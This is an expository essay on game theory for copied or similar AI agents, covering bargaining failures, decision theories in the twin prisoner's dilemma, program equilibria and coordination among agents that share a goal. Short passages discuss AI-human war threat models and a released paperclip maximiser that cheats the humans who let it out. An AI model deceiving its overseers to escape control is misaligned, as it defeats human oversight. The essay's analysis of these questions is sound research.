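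Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. Fearon noted that the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced that its chances were better than they thought, and that explaining how it meant to win might have reduced those chances.

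The second obstacle is that the agents may be unable to bind themselves to a bargain. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise. Repeated dealings don't help, because a dead victim can't retaliate. In the steel example, suppose that whoever attacks first wins with probability $q$. A surprise attack then yields $80q$ tonnes on average, and under any split at least one agent has 50 tonnes or less. So if $q$ is above 62.5 per cent, every split leaves at least one agent wanting to attack. Fearon doubted that an advantage of this size had often caused wars by itself. He didn't find leaders reasoning, even in July 1914, that one side would want to strike first however they settled their quarrel. He thought it more likely that a smaller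 advantage narrows the bargaining range and makes other problems worse.

Shifts in power create a similar problem even without surprise attacks. Suppose that 100 tonnes of steel arrive every year, that a war would permanently cut the supply by a fifth, and that A's chance of winning is 50 per cent this year but will be 80 per cent from next year. If B fights now, it can expect 40 tonnes a year. If it waits, it can get at most 100 tonnes this year and 36 a year afterwards, because by then A can secure 64 by fighting. B does better by attacking now if it expects the steel to keep coming for more than sixteen years and values later years as much as earlier ones. A would promise B 40 tonnes a year for ever to avoid this, but B knows that A will do better by breaking the promise once it is strong. In Powell's model, where $d$ is the share of the supply that war destroys, a patient agent attacks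 in advance when the rise in its rival's chance of winning, $\Delta$, satisfies $\Delta(1-d) > d$. In this example, that is a rise of more than 25 percentage points.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applied Fearon's model to a conflict between humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power. He expected trouble because each side would find it hard to judge the other's strength, the power of AI systems could grow in sudden jumps, and the two sides would have little in common on which to base tacit limits to the fighting, such as sparing cities. Two copies would probably find it easier than humans and AIs would to judge each other's strength and settle on tacit limits, since they have the same design and analyse evidence in the same way. But being copies does not protect them against shifts in power. If one copy finds a way to double its computing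 power first, the other has the same reason to strike early that B had above.

Fearon's third possibility is a stake that the agents can't divide, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. He found this the least convincing of the three, because the side that gives way can usually get money or some other concession in return, or the two can take turns or draw lots. Mafia families apparently avoided wars over construction contracts by holding lotteries. Steel is easy to divide, so the problem would hardly arise for A and B unless there were very little of it.

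### Ten tonnes, and each needs six

Now suppose there are only 10 tonnes of steel and each machine needs 6 to keep running. Suppose also that a machine's clips no longer count as its own once it dies. Two maximisers of $C$ would keep one machine running and melt the other. An equal split is useless to two selfish machines, because both die with 5 tonnes each. If they fight a war that destroys a fifth of the steel, the winner survives with 8 tonnes, so with even odds each machine's expected share is 4 tonnes.

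Fearon's result assumed that neither side would prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a sure half, but here a sure half is worth nothing. Powell showed that the machines still have a better option than war. They could toss a coin for the whole 10 tonnes, which gives each 5 on average. More generally, a lottery with the same odds as a war but no destruction is better for both sides.

The loser of the coin toss is supposed to hand over the steel and die, but if it fights, it has an even chance of surviving with 8 tonnes. So it fights, and both machines can predict this. Powell compared the lottery to binding arbitration, which suits both parties to a lawsuit because it is cheaper than going to court, but only if the loser can't go to court anyway. He concluded that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem.

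A more destructive war would make the coin toss easier to stick to. If fighting ruined more than 4 of the 10 tonnes, even the winner would die, so the loser of the toss would have nothing to gain by attacking. The machines might also take turns, if each could shut down for a year and restart without losing anything. Then 10 tonnes would be enough for both, though the first to shut down would have to trust the other to restart it.

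With two more tonnes, making 12, each machine could have the 6 it needs, while war would give it only 4.8 on average. With 15 tonnes, any split that gives each machine at least 6 would be at least as good for both as war.

### Does abundance bring peace?

Once both machines can survive, the effect of more steel depends on how much an agent values an extra tonne when it already has plenty. An agent with a linear goal, such as the standard paperclip maximiser, values every tonne equally. An agent with a logarithmic goal values every doubling equally, so going from 50 tonnes to 100 is as good as going from 50,000 to 100,000. An agent with a bounded goal stops caring about extra steel beyond some limit, say 1,000 tonnes.

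A logarithmic agent would not fight over 100 tonnes if losing would leave it with nothing, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. It would accept any share instead, however small, so a linear agent that knew this could exploit it by demanding 99 tonnes.

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk about what advanced AI could make possible, Eric Drexler (2018) used a logarithmic goal to argue that a great expansion of resources would make people less inclined to fight over them. Suppose A and B have 50 tonnes each. If the total grows by half and A takes 90 per cent of it, B falls to 15 tonnes. If the total grows a thousandfold and A takes 90 per cent, B has 10,000 tonnes, 200 times what it started with. Drexler also argued that A would gain little by taking everything instead of a reasonable share, and that trying to take everything would be risky.

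Suppose that A can either accept half of the new total or try to seize all of it, and that if it fails it is left with its present 50 tonnes. The table gives the chance of success above which A should try.

| A's goal | Total grows to 150 tonnes | Total grows to 100,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 25% | just under 50% |
| Logarithmic | 37% | 91% |
| Bounded at 1,000 tonnes | 25% | never worth trying |

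So Drexler's argument works for a logarithmic agent, but only because the agent has so much to lose. Seizing everything would still double its share, and it values every doubling equally. If it lost nothing by failing, it would try no matter how much it already had.

In a 2024 essay also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler granted that a strictly logarithmic agent values every doubling equally, but he thought most people would care far more about doubling an income of 100,000 dollars than one of 100 million. He also said that his argument needs a single decision about the whole expansion. If the steel doubles ten times and A instead considers only the next doubling each time, it should try to seize everything whenever its chance of success is above 50 per cent, and it faces that choice ten times.

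The agents have less reason to fight if their goals are bounded. Once each has its 1,000 tonnes of paperclips, neither needs the other's steel to make more. They may still want it for security, like Bostrom's machine that keeps acquiring resources to check that it really has 32 paperclips.

Abundance helps much less if the agents are linear. However large the total gets, A should still try to seize everything if it has an even chance of succeeding. If war destroys a fixed fraction of the steel, the bargaining range grows in proportion to the total, so the agents' incentives stay the same. If war destroys a fixed amount, abundance makes attacking more attractive. When war destroys 20 tonnes out of 100, a surprise attack is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 62.5 per cent, but when the total is 100,000 tonnes, that threshold falls to about 50.01 per cent.

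Abundance may even make agents more linear. Forethought argues that very rich people will already have satisfied their easy wants, leaving those that keep growing with resources. For example, someone who wants a comfortable house and as many paperclips as possible is easy to bargain with until they have the house and only want more paperclips.

Abundance doesn't help agents that want to be ahead of each other. If A maximises $C_A - C_B$ and B maximises $C_B - C_A$, a clip that B loses is as good for A as a clip that A gains. If they are equally strong, both expect a difference of zero from a war, however much steel it destroys. An equal split also gives them zero, and under any other split one of them would rather fight. Drexler mentioned the desire for relative status as a limit on his argument, but he thought great wealth would soften it somewhat, because everyone could live well even if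 the gap between rich and poor remained.

Forethought also points out that similar values can make bargaining harder. Two people who care about worship but follow different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because no single act worships both gods. Two selfish paperclip maximisers are in a similar position, since they want the same steel for the same purpose and a clip usually belongs to only one of them. They could avoid this conflict with what Forethought calls a hybrid good, which serves both goals at once. If each machine's program counts a clip as *mine* whenever it has that machine's serial number on it, A and B could stamp both numbers on every clip. Each clip would then count for both of them, and they would have as little to fight about as two maximisers of $C$.

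## Does being a copy of one's rival make cooperation rational?

Suppose A and B can't stamp two serial numbers on a clip, and can't talk, trade or enforce a promise. They own a wire mill together. Each works in a sealed half of the building and must decide tonight whether to run its half or strip it for metal. If both run the mill, each gets 3 million clips. If only one strips its half, it gets 5 million and the other gets nothing. If both strip, each gets 1 million. They will never deal with each other again, and each wants only its own paperclips.

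Running the mill counts as cooperating, and stripping it counts as defecting. The table lists A's clips first, then B's, in millions.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Because B is A's copy, this ordinary prisoner's dilemma becomes a twin prisoner's dilemma. B runs the same program, has the same memories up to tonight and faces the same choice, so A can be almost certain that B will choose whatever A chooses. Philosophers disagree about whether that gives A a reason to cooperate.

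### Three ways to weigh the choice

Under causal decision theory, an agent should do whatever would cause the best results. Let $q$ be the probability, in A's opinion, that B cooperates. Nothing A does tonight can affect B, so $q$ is the same whichever act A is considering, and the advantage of defecting is

$$[5q + 1(1-q)] - 3q = 1 + q$$

This is positive for every value of $q$, so A defects. B reasons in the same way, and each gets 1 million clips.

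Under evidential decision theory, an agent should do whatever it would be best pleased to learn that it had done. A's own choice is evidence about B's, so the probability that B cooperates now depends on which act A is considering. Let $p$ be the chance that B chooses as A does, and suppose that it is the same whether A cooperates or defects. Then

$$EU(\text{cooperate}) = 3p, \qquad EU(\text{defect}) = 1p + 5(1-p) = 5 - 4p$$

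Cooperating is better if $3p > 5 - 4p$, which means $p > 5/7$, or about 71 per cent. If A is 75 per cent sure that B will make the same choice, it expects 2.25 million clips from cooperating and 2 million from defecting. At 70 per cent, it expects 2.1 million from cooperating and 2.2 million from defecting, so it defects. The threshold depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector got 50 million clips instead of 5 million, A would have to be more than 96 per cent sure.

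More recently, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best outcome. Their analogy is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly and one shows 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, the other will too. A and B compute the same function on the same inputs, so they will make the same choice. A gets 3 million clips if both cooperate and 1 million if both defect, so A cooperates.

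Evidential and functional agents both cooperate with a perfect copy, but they treat other correlations differently. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an old puzzle about an imaginary world in which smoking doesn't cause cancer. A lesion in an artery makes people love smoking and also, in 99 per cent of cases, gives them cancer. On the standard version of evidential theory, someone who would enjoy smoking should abstain, because smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion. Some evidential theorists have refined the theory so that it permits smoking. Causal and functional agents both smoke. The lesion doesn't compute the smoker's decision, so its presence doesn't depend on the decision function's output. The difference matters to A if B comes from the same factory but isn't a copy, and A has noticed that machines from that factory tend to act alike. An evidential A would count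 any such tendency in favour of cooperating, while a functional A would first want to know whether the machines act alike because they reason alike.

### Why causal theorists still defect

The philosopher David Lewis thought that defecting was rational even against a perfect twin. His argument starts from Newcomb's problem, in which someone is given an opaque box and may also take a transparent box containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if a reliable predictor predicted that they would leave the $1,000, and nothing otherwise.

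In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) removed the details of this story that don't affect the choice. The prediction needn't come first, as long as the chooser can't affect it. Nobody has to make a prediction at all, as long as the million depends on some process that could have been used to predict the choice. The best such process is a simulation, which means putting a replica of the chooser in a replica of the predicament and seeing what it does. Another prisoner facing the same offer is such a replica, though perhaps a poor one. So each prisoner can take a thousand for certain, and will get a million if and only if the other doesn't take theirs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Lewis concluded that it consists of two Newcomb problems side by side.

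He also showed that the prisoners need to be only slightly alike for evidential and causal theorists to disagree. Let $r$ be the thousand divided by the million. The theorists disagree once the chance that the prisoners choose alike, averaged over one prisoner's two possible choices, exceeds $(1+r)/2$, or 50.05 per cent. At the wire mill the threshold is much higher because A gains 1 or 2 million clips by defecting and only 3 or 4 million from B's cooperation.

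Lewis accepted that those who leave the thousand will probably get a million, and that those who cooperate with a like-minded partner will probably find that the partner cooperates too. He denied that this was a reason to do either. Whether or not B cooperates, A would get more clips by defecting. On this view, A's choice is evidence of B's choice but doesn't affect it.

Causal theorists usually answer the complaint that their agents end up poorer by saying that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. One can invent a problem to reward any rule. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a rule of always picking the option that comes first in the alphabet, which would do well if a predictor paid people for following it. But they argue that the comparison fails because Newcomb's predictor rewards people for what they will decide, however they reach the decision, and anyone can get the million by being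 predictably willing to leave the thousand. This seems to answer the charge that the game is rigged, but it doesn't address Lewis's main point, that no one who took the thousand would have done better by leaving it.

The two sides agree about what A should do before it is copied. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a causal agent would eagerly bind itself to leave the thousand if it could do so before the predictor made the prediction. Likewise, a causal machine that expects to be copied and then sent to the mill should first rewrite itself to cooperate with its copy, just as Dai's selfish agents had a reason to change their goals before the copying. So the dispute matters mainly for machines that were copied without warning or never thought to prepare.

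### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter took the opposite side from Lewis. In a June 1983 column, reprinted in a later collection (Hofstadter, 1985, *Sanity and Survival*), he described writing to twenty friends and offering them the payoffs in the table above, in dollars. Each friend was to choose once, without consulting the others, and that choice would be played against each of the other nineteen. Each would get 57 dollars if all of them cooperated and 19 if all of them defected.

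Hofstadter thought that perfectly rational players should cooperate. He argued that if reason settles the question, they will all reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren in different states will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. Rational players will therefore either all cooperate or all defect, and each does better if all cooperate, which earns them 57 dollars each. He called people who reason in this way superrational.

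A causal theorist can accept nearly all of this. She can agree that if reason settles the question, all rational players will do the same thing, but she thinks they will all defect. Hofstadter also needs to treat the choice as one between a world where everyone cooperates and a world where everyone defects, which Lewis refused to do. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) described the idea that knowing one another to be similarly clever is enough for cooperation as controversial, "to say the least".

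Hofstadter's friends were also poor copies of one another. Of the first seven whose answers he reported, five defected and two cooperated, one of them after tossing a coin. Robert Axelrod, whose research had shown how well cooperation does in repeated games, defected without hesitation. Two people picked at random from those seven would have chosen alike 52 per cent of the time, far below the 71 per cent that the evidential argument requires. Hofstadter later wished that his letter had stressed how rational all the players were, which might have raised the figure, though two copies of one program would choose alike without that reminder.

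### How alike do copies have to be?

A copy's decision is a good guide to one's own only if the copy is in the same situation. Lewis specified a replica of the person in a replica of the predicament. The same program can give different outputs for different inputs. If B's half of the mill is nearly worn out and A's is new, the program may well lead B to strip its half and A to run its own. The order of choice also matters. If B chooses first and A learns what it chose, A's decision no longer gives it evidence about B's, so an A that follows evidential decision theory will defect whatever B chose.

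Usually A won't know exactly how alike they still are. Let $s$ be the probability that B is still doing the same calculation on the same inputs, and suppose that otherwise B cooperates with probability $q$, regardless of what A does. Cooperating gives A $3s + 3q(1-s)$ on average, and defecting gives it $s + (1+4q)(1-s)$. So A should cooperate, on the evidential or functional view, if

$$2s > (1+q)(1-s)$$

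If a B that had drifted away would certainly defect, $s$ has to be more than 1/3. If it would certainly cooperate, $s$ has to be more than 1/2. The threshold is higher in the second case because A gives up 2 million clips by cooperating with a machine that would cooperate anyway, but only 1 million by cooperating with one that would defect. If the drifted B would toss a coin, $s$ has to be more than 3/7. This is equivalent to the 5/7 threshold, because a coin toss matches A's choice half the time.

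Small differences between the copies can add up until cooperation is no longer rational. Suppose that each day of separate experience brings a 1 per cent chance that B permanently stops sharing A's calculation and chooses at random instead. In that case, A should cooperate with B for the first 84 days after the copying and defect from then on.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) built this kind of uncertainty into a definition of equilibrium in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, which also reports tests of how language models respond to being told that they are similar. Under this definition, an agent considering a change of strategy assigns some probability to the other making the same change. If that probability is zero, the result is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If it is one, the agents must play the strategy that is best for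 them when they all play it, which at the mill is to cooperate. Kundu and colleagues pointed out that agents rarely meet exact copies of themselves. To be exact copies, two systems built on a language model would need the same underlying model at the same numerical precision, the same surrounding software and the same instructions.

### Programs that read each other

Now suppose that A and B each send a program to the mill to choose for them, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. This makes cooperation possible even for causal agents.

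Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, relied on an idea that John von Neumann had set out in the 1940s. A program is a list of instructions, but it is also a file, which other programs can read and compare. In Tennenholtz's example, both players submit this program:

```
IF P1 = P2 THEN DO (1,0);
ELSE DO (0,1);
STOP;
```

P1 and P2 are the texts of the two submitted programs. The first line compares them, and if they are identical, the instruction DO (1,0) makes the program cooperate with probability 1 and defect with probability 0. The second line makes it defect with probability 1 in every other case. The last line ends the program.

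If both players submit this program, the texts match and both programs cooperate. If A submits anything else, the texts differ, B's program defects, and A gets at most 1 million clips instead of 3 million. The same is true for B, so neither player can gain by switching programs while the other keeps this one. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. Lewis could not object to it, because A's choice of text affects what B's program does.

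Tennenholtz proved that the same trick can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimise its payoff. At the mill, a machine can always secure 1 million clips by defecting. So there is an equilibrium in which A always cooperates and B defects half the time, which gives A 1.5 million clips on average and B 4 million. Both players submit the same text in this equilibrium too. The program refers to the number of the player using it and has one instruction for player 1 and another for player 2. So even when two players submit identical programs, one can systematically do better than the other.

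Cooperation that depends on identical text is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a copy changed only by an added comment, which has no effect on what the program does. The original will defect against it. Barasz and colleagues compared a population of programs that depend on identical text to a war between incompatible cliques.

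One alternative is for each program to run the other and see what it does. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied programs of this type in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Such programs treat any two opponents alike if they act alike. In the obvious version, however, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on, so neither ever finishes.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues avoided the endless loop by having the programs look for proofs. Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as the proofs are sound, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

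Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is not obvious, because each cooperates if it can prove that the other will and otherwise defects, so mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation. The proof that they cooperate uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. By this theorem, if a system of arithmetic can prove $\Box P \to P$, where $\Box P$ means "there is a proof of $P$", then it can prove $P$ itself.

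Let $P_A$ be the statement that A's FairBot cooperates with B's, and $P_B$ the statement that B's cooperates with A's. By the way the programs work, $\Box P_A \to P_B$ and $\Box P_B \to P_A$. Now suppose there were a proof of the combined statement "$P_A$ and $P_B$". There would then be a proof of each half, so both programs would cooperate, and the combined statement would be true. This reasoning is itself a proof of

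$$\Box(P_A \wedge P_B) \to (P_A \wedge P_B)$$

and by Löb's theorem the system can therefore prove $P_A \wedge P_B$. Both programs find the proof, and both cooperate.

Two FairBots will cooperate even if their texts differ. They can be written in different programming languages or use somewhat different systems of logic. A real computer can't search through infinitely many proofs, but versions of the theorem for proofs of limited length give the same result if the limit is high enough.

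FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though defecting would bring in 5 million clips instead of 3 million. So Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which requires a second proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but exploits the unconditional cooperator. They compared an unconditional cooperator to a cold virus, since nobody thinks they owe the virus anything for not mutating into something that puts its host in hospital.

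They answered "In a word, no, not yet" when asked whether their results mean that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. Their agents exchange source code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations. Real agents can't count on a perfect exchange or on being able to finish such computations.

### Cooperation from a single number

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) assume that agents know much less about each other. The agents see only a number that measures how different their policies are, with some random noise, and can't read each other's code. Each player chooses a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the number is no higher than that.

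Suppose the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus noise spread evenly between 0 and 1. If A's threshold is 1/2 and B's is 3/4, the gap is 1/4, so A's agent cooperates with probability 1/4 and B's with probability 1/2. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. A might then lower its threshold a little so that its agent sometimes defects, but this also makes the two policies less alike, so B's agent starts to defect too, half as often as A's.

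Whether that is enough to deter A depends on the payoffs. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, a lone defector gets 4 and the other payoffs are the same as at the mill. A gains 2 in total from its two extra defections but loses 3 from B's one extra defection, so it does best to keep its threshold unchanged. At the mill, a lone defector gets 5, so A gains 4 and still loses only 3, and cooperation breaks down. A more sensitive measure would restore it. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with a suitable measure of difference, seeing a single number can support every outcome that reading the full code can, apart from borderline cases.

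They also trained neural networks to play such games. Networks that started from random settings generally learned to defect. Networks that had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against randomly generated opponents reached partial cooperation.

### The same mill with a shared goal

All these devices are for agents that want different things. If A and B both maximise $C$, the total number of paperclips, each agent's payoff for any outcome is the sum of the two numbers given for that outcome in the first table.

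| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 6 | 5 |
| A defects | 5 | 2 |

If B cooperates, A's cooperation raises the total from 5 million to 6 million. If B defects, A's cooperation raises it from 2 million to 5 million. A should therefore cooperate whatever B does, by the same kind of argument that led the selfish A to defect. Lewis, Hofstadter, and Yudkowsky and Soares would all advise A to cooperate. This holds whether B is a copy, a stranger or a machine that picks at random, and A doesn't need to read B's code.

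Adding the payoffs doesn't always make cooperation best. If a lone defector got 7 million clips, the total would be highest when exactly one machine stripped its half. The machines would still have no conflict, but they would need to decide which of them should do it.

Two agents can share a decision procedure without sharing a goal. Yudkowsky described an extreme case in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post of 3 September 2008. He thought the usual story about two prisoners was misleading because most readers feel some loyalty towards an accomplice, even when told not to. So he replaced the prisoners with humanity and a paperclip maximiser from another universe. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and the only substance that can cure them can also be made into paperclips. If both sides cooperate, two billion people live and the maximiser gets two paperclips. If only the humans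 defect, three billion live and it gets none. If only the maximiser defects, nobody is saved and it gets three. If both defect, one billion live and it gets one.

Neither side cares what the other gains. The maximiser wants paperclips only in its own universe, so it can't hope that the survivors will make some for it. Yet both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The two payoffs don't add up to anything that either side wants, so the second table has no counterpart here. Humanity could have a reason to cooperate only if the maximiser's choice were tied to humanity's, as a copy's would be. If the value of the outcome is proportional to the number of lives, the evidential calculation favours cooperation only when humanity is more than 75 per cent sure that the two sides will choose alike.

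Agents with opposed goals might still cooperate if they make decisions in the same way. In *The Mad Scientist Decision Problem*, a scientist has written two AIs that differ only in their goals. One shares human values and the other wants paperclips. She tosses a coin to decide which to start, and it selects the humane one, which learns about the toss and its twin years later. A commenter suggested that it should still turn 60 per cent of the universe into paperclips, if the twin would have left 40 per cent to humanity had the coin fallen the other way. Before the toss, both sides stand to gain from this deal. The paperclip maximiser gets 60 per cent for certain instead of an even chance of everything, and humanity may well prefer a certain 40 per cent to the same gamble. Each AI would keep its side only if it could prove, by the method of Barasz and colleagues, that the two would keep or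 break the deal together. Another commenter saw no point in the deal unless the humane AI cared about a world in which the coin had fallen differently. Like the counterfactual mugging in the previous section, the deal requires an agent to give something up after it has learned that it will get nothing back.

Soares has argued that agents with his and Yudkowsky's decision theory aren't good-natured, though people imagine they are when they hear that such agents cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas. A paperclip maximiser of this kind cooperates only if it gets more paperclips that way, so he doesn't share some people's hope that it would leave humanity a few stars. It would normally defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" painted on it, because the rock's behaviour doesn't depend on the machine's. In his view, humans who release such a machine without being able to tell whether it will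 repay them are in the rock's position. Suppose they judge that there is a 50 per cent chance it will share the universe, and let it out. A machine that meant to cheat them would have got out just as easily, and would end up with twice as many paperclips as one that shared.

When the rock is in B's half of the mill, a selfish A that follows functional decision theory defects, because it gets 5 million clips instead of 3 million. An A that wants as many clips as possible in the world, whoever owns them, cooperates, because that makes 6 million in total instead of 5 million.

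## Can agents that share one goal still work against each other?

Two maximisers of $C$ have no reason to rob each other, because every clip counts equally for both. They may still make far fewer clips than they could have. A and B could easily share the hundred tonnes of steel because they knew the same things and could agree on a plan. If they have to choose separately, they may get stuck with a poor plan that neither can improve alone, or both go to the same mine. If they know different things, working out the best plan may take more computing than they will ever have. If they disagree about how to make the most paperclips, they may have a reason to fight.

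### Ten million clips or six

Suppose A and B run a production line that makes 6 million clips a day from thin wire. If both convert their machines to thick wire, the line will make 10 million. If only one converts, the parts won't fit together and the line will make nothing. They must decide tonight, and neither can see or influence what the other does. The table gives the daily total in millions of clips.

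| | B converts | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A converts | 10 | 0 |
| A doesn't | 0 | 6 |

The numbers come from Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), in which two characters, Whiff and Poof, each decide whether to push a button. Regan was testing act-utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if no other act available to the agent would have better consequences. An act-utilitarian resembles a maximiser of $C$ because both have an agent-neutral goal.

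If both push, each acts rightly, because not pushing would have reduced the total from 10 units to 0. If neither pushes, each also acts rightly, because pushing alone would have reduced it from 6 to 0. So both can do what the theory requires and still produce 4 units less than they could have.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie, discussing a similar example, thought that rational people of goodwill who understood the situation would act as if they had agreed on the best plan. Regan granted that it might be obvious what Whiff and Poof should do, but denied that act-utilitarianism made it obvious. Under that theory, what Whiff should do depends on what Poof does. If Poof for some reason doesn't push, Whiff shouldn't push either.

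One might also argue that because Whiff and Poof are in the same position, they must act alike, and that they should therefore both push. Regan answered with another game, which is worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. They can get at most 3 by acting alike. To get 4, they must act differently even though their positions are identical.

If A thinks B will convert with probability $q$, A should convert when $10q > 6(1-q)$, which means $q > 3/8$. The line therefore stays on thin wire only if each machine thinks the other probably won't convert. Exact copies that follow evidential or functional decision theory would both convert, because each would compare 10 million clips if both convert with 6 million if neither does.

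Under Regan's remedy, co-operative utilitarianism, each agent first finds out who else is willing and able to cooperate, then does its part in the best plan for that group, given what everyone outside the group will do. The blog post *Co-operative Utilitarianism* explains that if Poof is not a cooperator and won't push, Whiff's best option is not to push either. Regan proved that no theory of the form "an agent should do the act which ..." can guarantee the best possible result for every group of agents that follows it. "Do whatever maximises expected paperclips" has that form, so a programmer who wants two maximisers to work well together has to give them a further procedure for choosing among plans.

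Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our “Best”?*, attributes the problem to the way act-utilitarianism treats other people's behaviour as a given. Many of those people are also trying to work out what they ought to do, so their conclusions partly determine the situation everyone is reacting to. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed a related idea called team reasoning. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", finds the best combination of acts, and does its own part in it. Bacharach also allowed for team members who might not reason this way. If A thinks that B either reasons as a team member or leaves its machines alone, the 3/8 threshold applies again, now to the chance that B is a team reasoner.

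### Would they believe each other?

The legal philosopher D. H. Hodgson doubted that perfectly rational act-utilitarians could make use of a message that would seem to solve the problem, such as A radioing "I have converted" so that B converts too. MIT OpenCourseWare's ethics handout on *Is Act-Utilitarianism Self-Defeating?* quotes his charge that acting on their principle "would probably have worse consequences" than following more specific moral rules, even if nobody misapplied it.

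He argues that A's reason to tell the truth and B's reason to believe it depend on each other. A wants B to have true beliefs, but telling the truth helps only if B is likely to believe it, and B has a reason to believe A only if A has a reason to tell the truth. If A talks nonsense over the radio and B ignores it, neither can improve matters by changing alone, as with the thin wire.

David Lewis replied in a 1972 article, *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness*. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, Hodgson had tacitly assumed that his utilitarians could reason only from what he had stipulated in describing them. Real utilitarians might also know, for example, that people who use certain words have generally used them truthfully. *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, a book chapter on the dispute, argues that this only moves the problem to an earlier stage, because no such precedent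 could start in a society whose one public principle is to maximise utility.

Lewis's argument seems stronger for machines. Copies come with the same code book and the same rule for using it, so they don't have to establish a precedent. Two maximisers from different makers might start with no signals in common, but they could easily begin to communicate. Once B notices that A's messages match the facts slightly more often than chance, B will make more clips by listening, and then A will make more by being accurate. Selfish machines can't count on this, because A may gain by misleading B once B listens.

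### Two machines, two mines

Now suppose there are two equally good mines, each with enough ore for 10 million clips a day, and one machine can use all of it. A and B run the same deterministic program on the same inputs, so they go to the same mine and together make 10 million clips instead of 20 million. Being identical helps two copies get past the thin wire, but it is a handicap here because the best plan requires them to act differently.

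They could each toss a coin. They would then split up half the time and make 15 million clips a day on average. If they can see when they have failed to split up, and toss again each morning until they succeed, they will need two days on average. The coins have to be real, because most programs produce "random" numbers by applying a formula to a starting number, the seed, and two copies with the same seed will get the same sequence of heads and tails.

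Chance works less well in larger groups. If ten machines each pick one of ten mines at random each day, they cover 6.5 mines on average and all ten only about once in 2,756 days. In Regan's second game, the best result is for exactly one person to push. If the two people choose independently at random, they do best when each pushes with probability 0.8. That gives 3.2 units on average, slightly more than the 3 they get if both push, but well below the 4 they get if only one does.

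Labels solve the problem completely. If the machines have different serial numbers and the program sends the lower number to the northern mine, they split up every time. Both machines can run the same program, as long as its inputs differ. Sending odd numbers north would be a worse rule, because both numbers might be odd. A difference in position can also be enough, since two machines that approach from opposite sides and both turn left will end up at different mines. Using serial numbers this way doesn't make the goal agent-relative, because A still doesn't care which machine gets the northern mine.

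### Partners who learned separately

Matching is easy for exact copies but can be hard for agents that are only similar. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes two strangers who each choose one of ten levers and get a point if they choose the same one. If nothing distinguishes the levers, the strangers can only pick at random and will match one time in ten. If one lever is worth only 0.9 points, it stands out, so two sensible strangers will both choose it and get 0.9 for certain. If they both picked at random among the nine better levers, they would average 0.11.

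An agent trained by self-play, or practising with itself, never learns to choose the 0.9 lever. It can always match its own choice, so it settles on one of the levers that pay a full point. Another agent trained the same way may settle on a different one. Other-play prevents this by giving the two players differently labelled versions of the same game during training, so that habits based on arbitrary labels stop working.

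Hu and colleagues tested both methods on Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score. Players see one another's cards but not their own, and they give hints to help the team play its cards in the right order. A perfect score is 25. The researchers trained twelve agents with each method, using four neural network designs and three random seeds. They then paired every agent with itself and with the other eleven. SAD is the basic self-play method, and the "extra task" makes an agent practise predicting whether each card in its hand is playable.

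| Training | Paired with itself | Paired with the others |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All the agents had the same goal and played nearly perfectly with themselves, but the basic agents played very badly with one another because they had developed different private codes. One agent would name a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner would take that to mean "play your second". The gap is partly due to the agents' different network designs. An earlier self-play agent published by two of the same researchers scored 23.99 with itself and still scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed.

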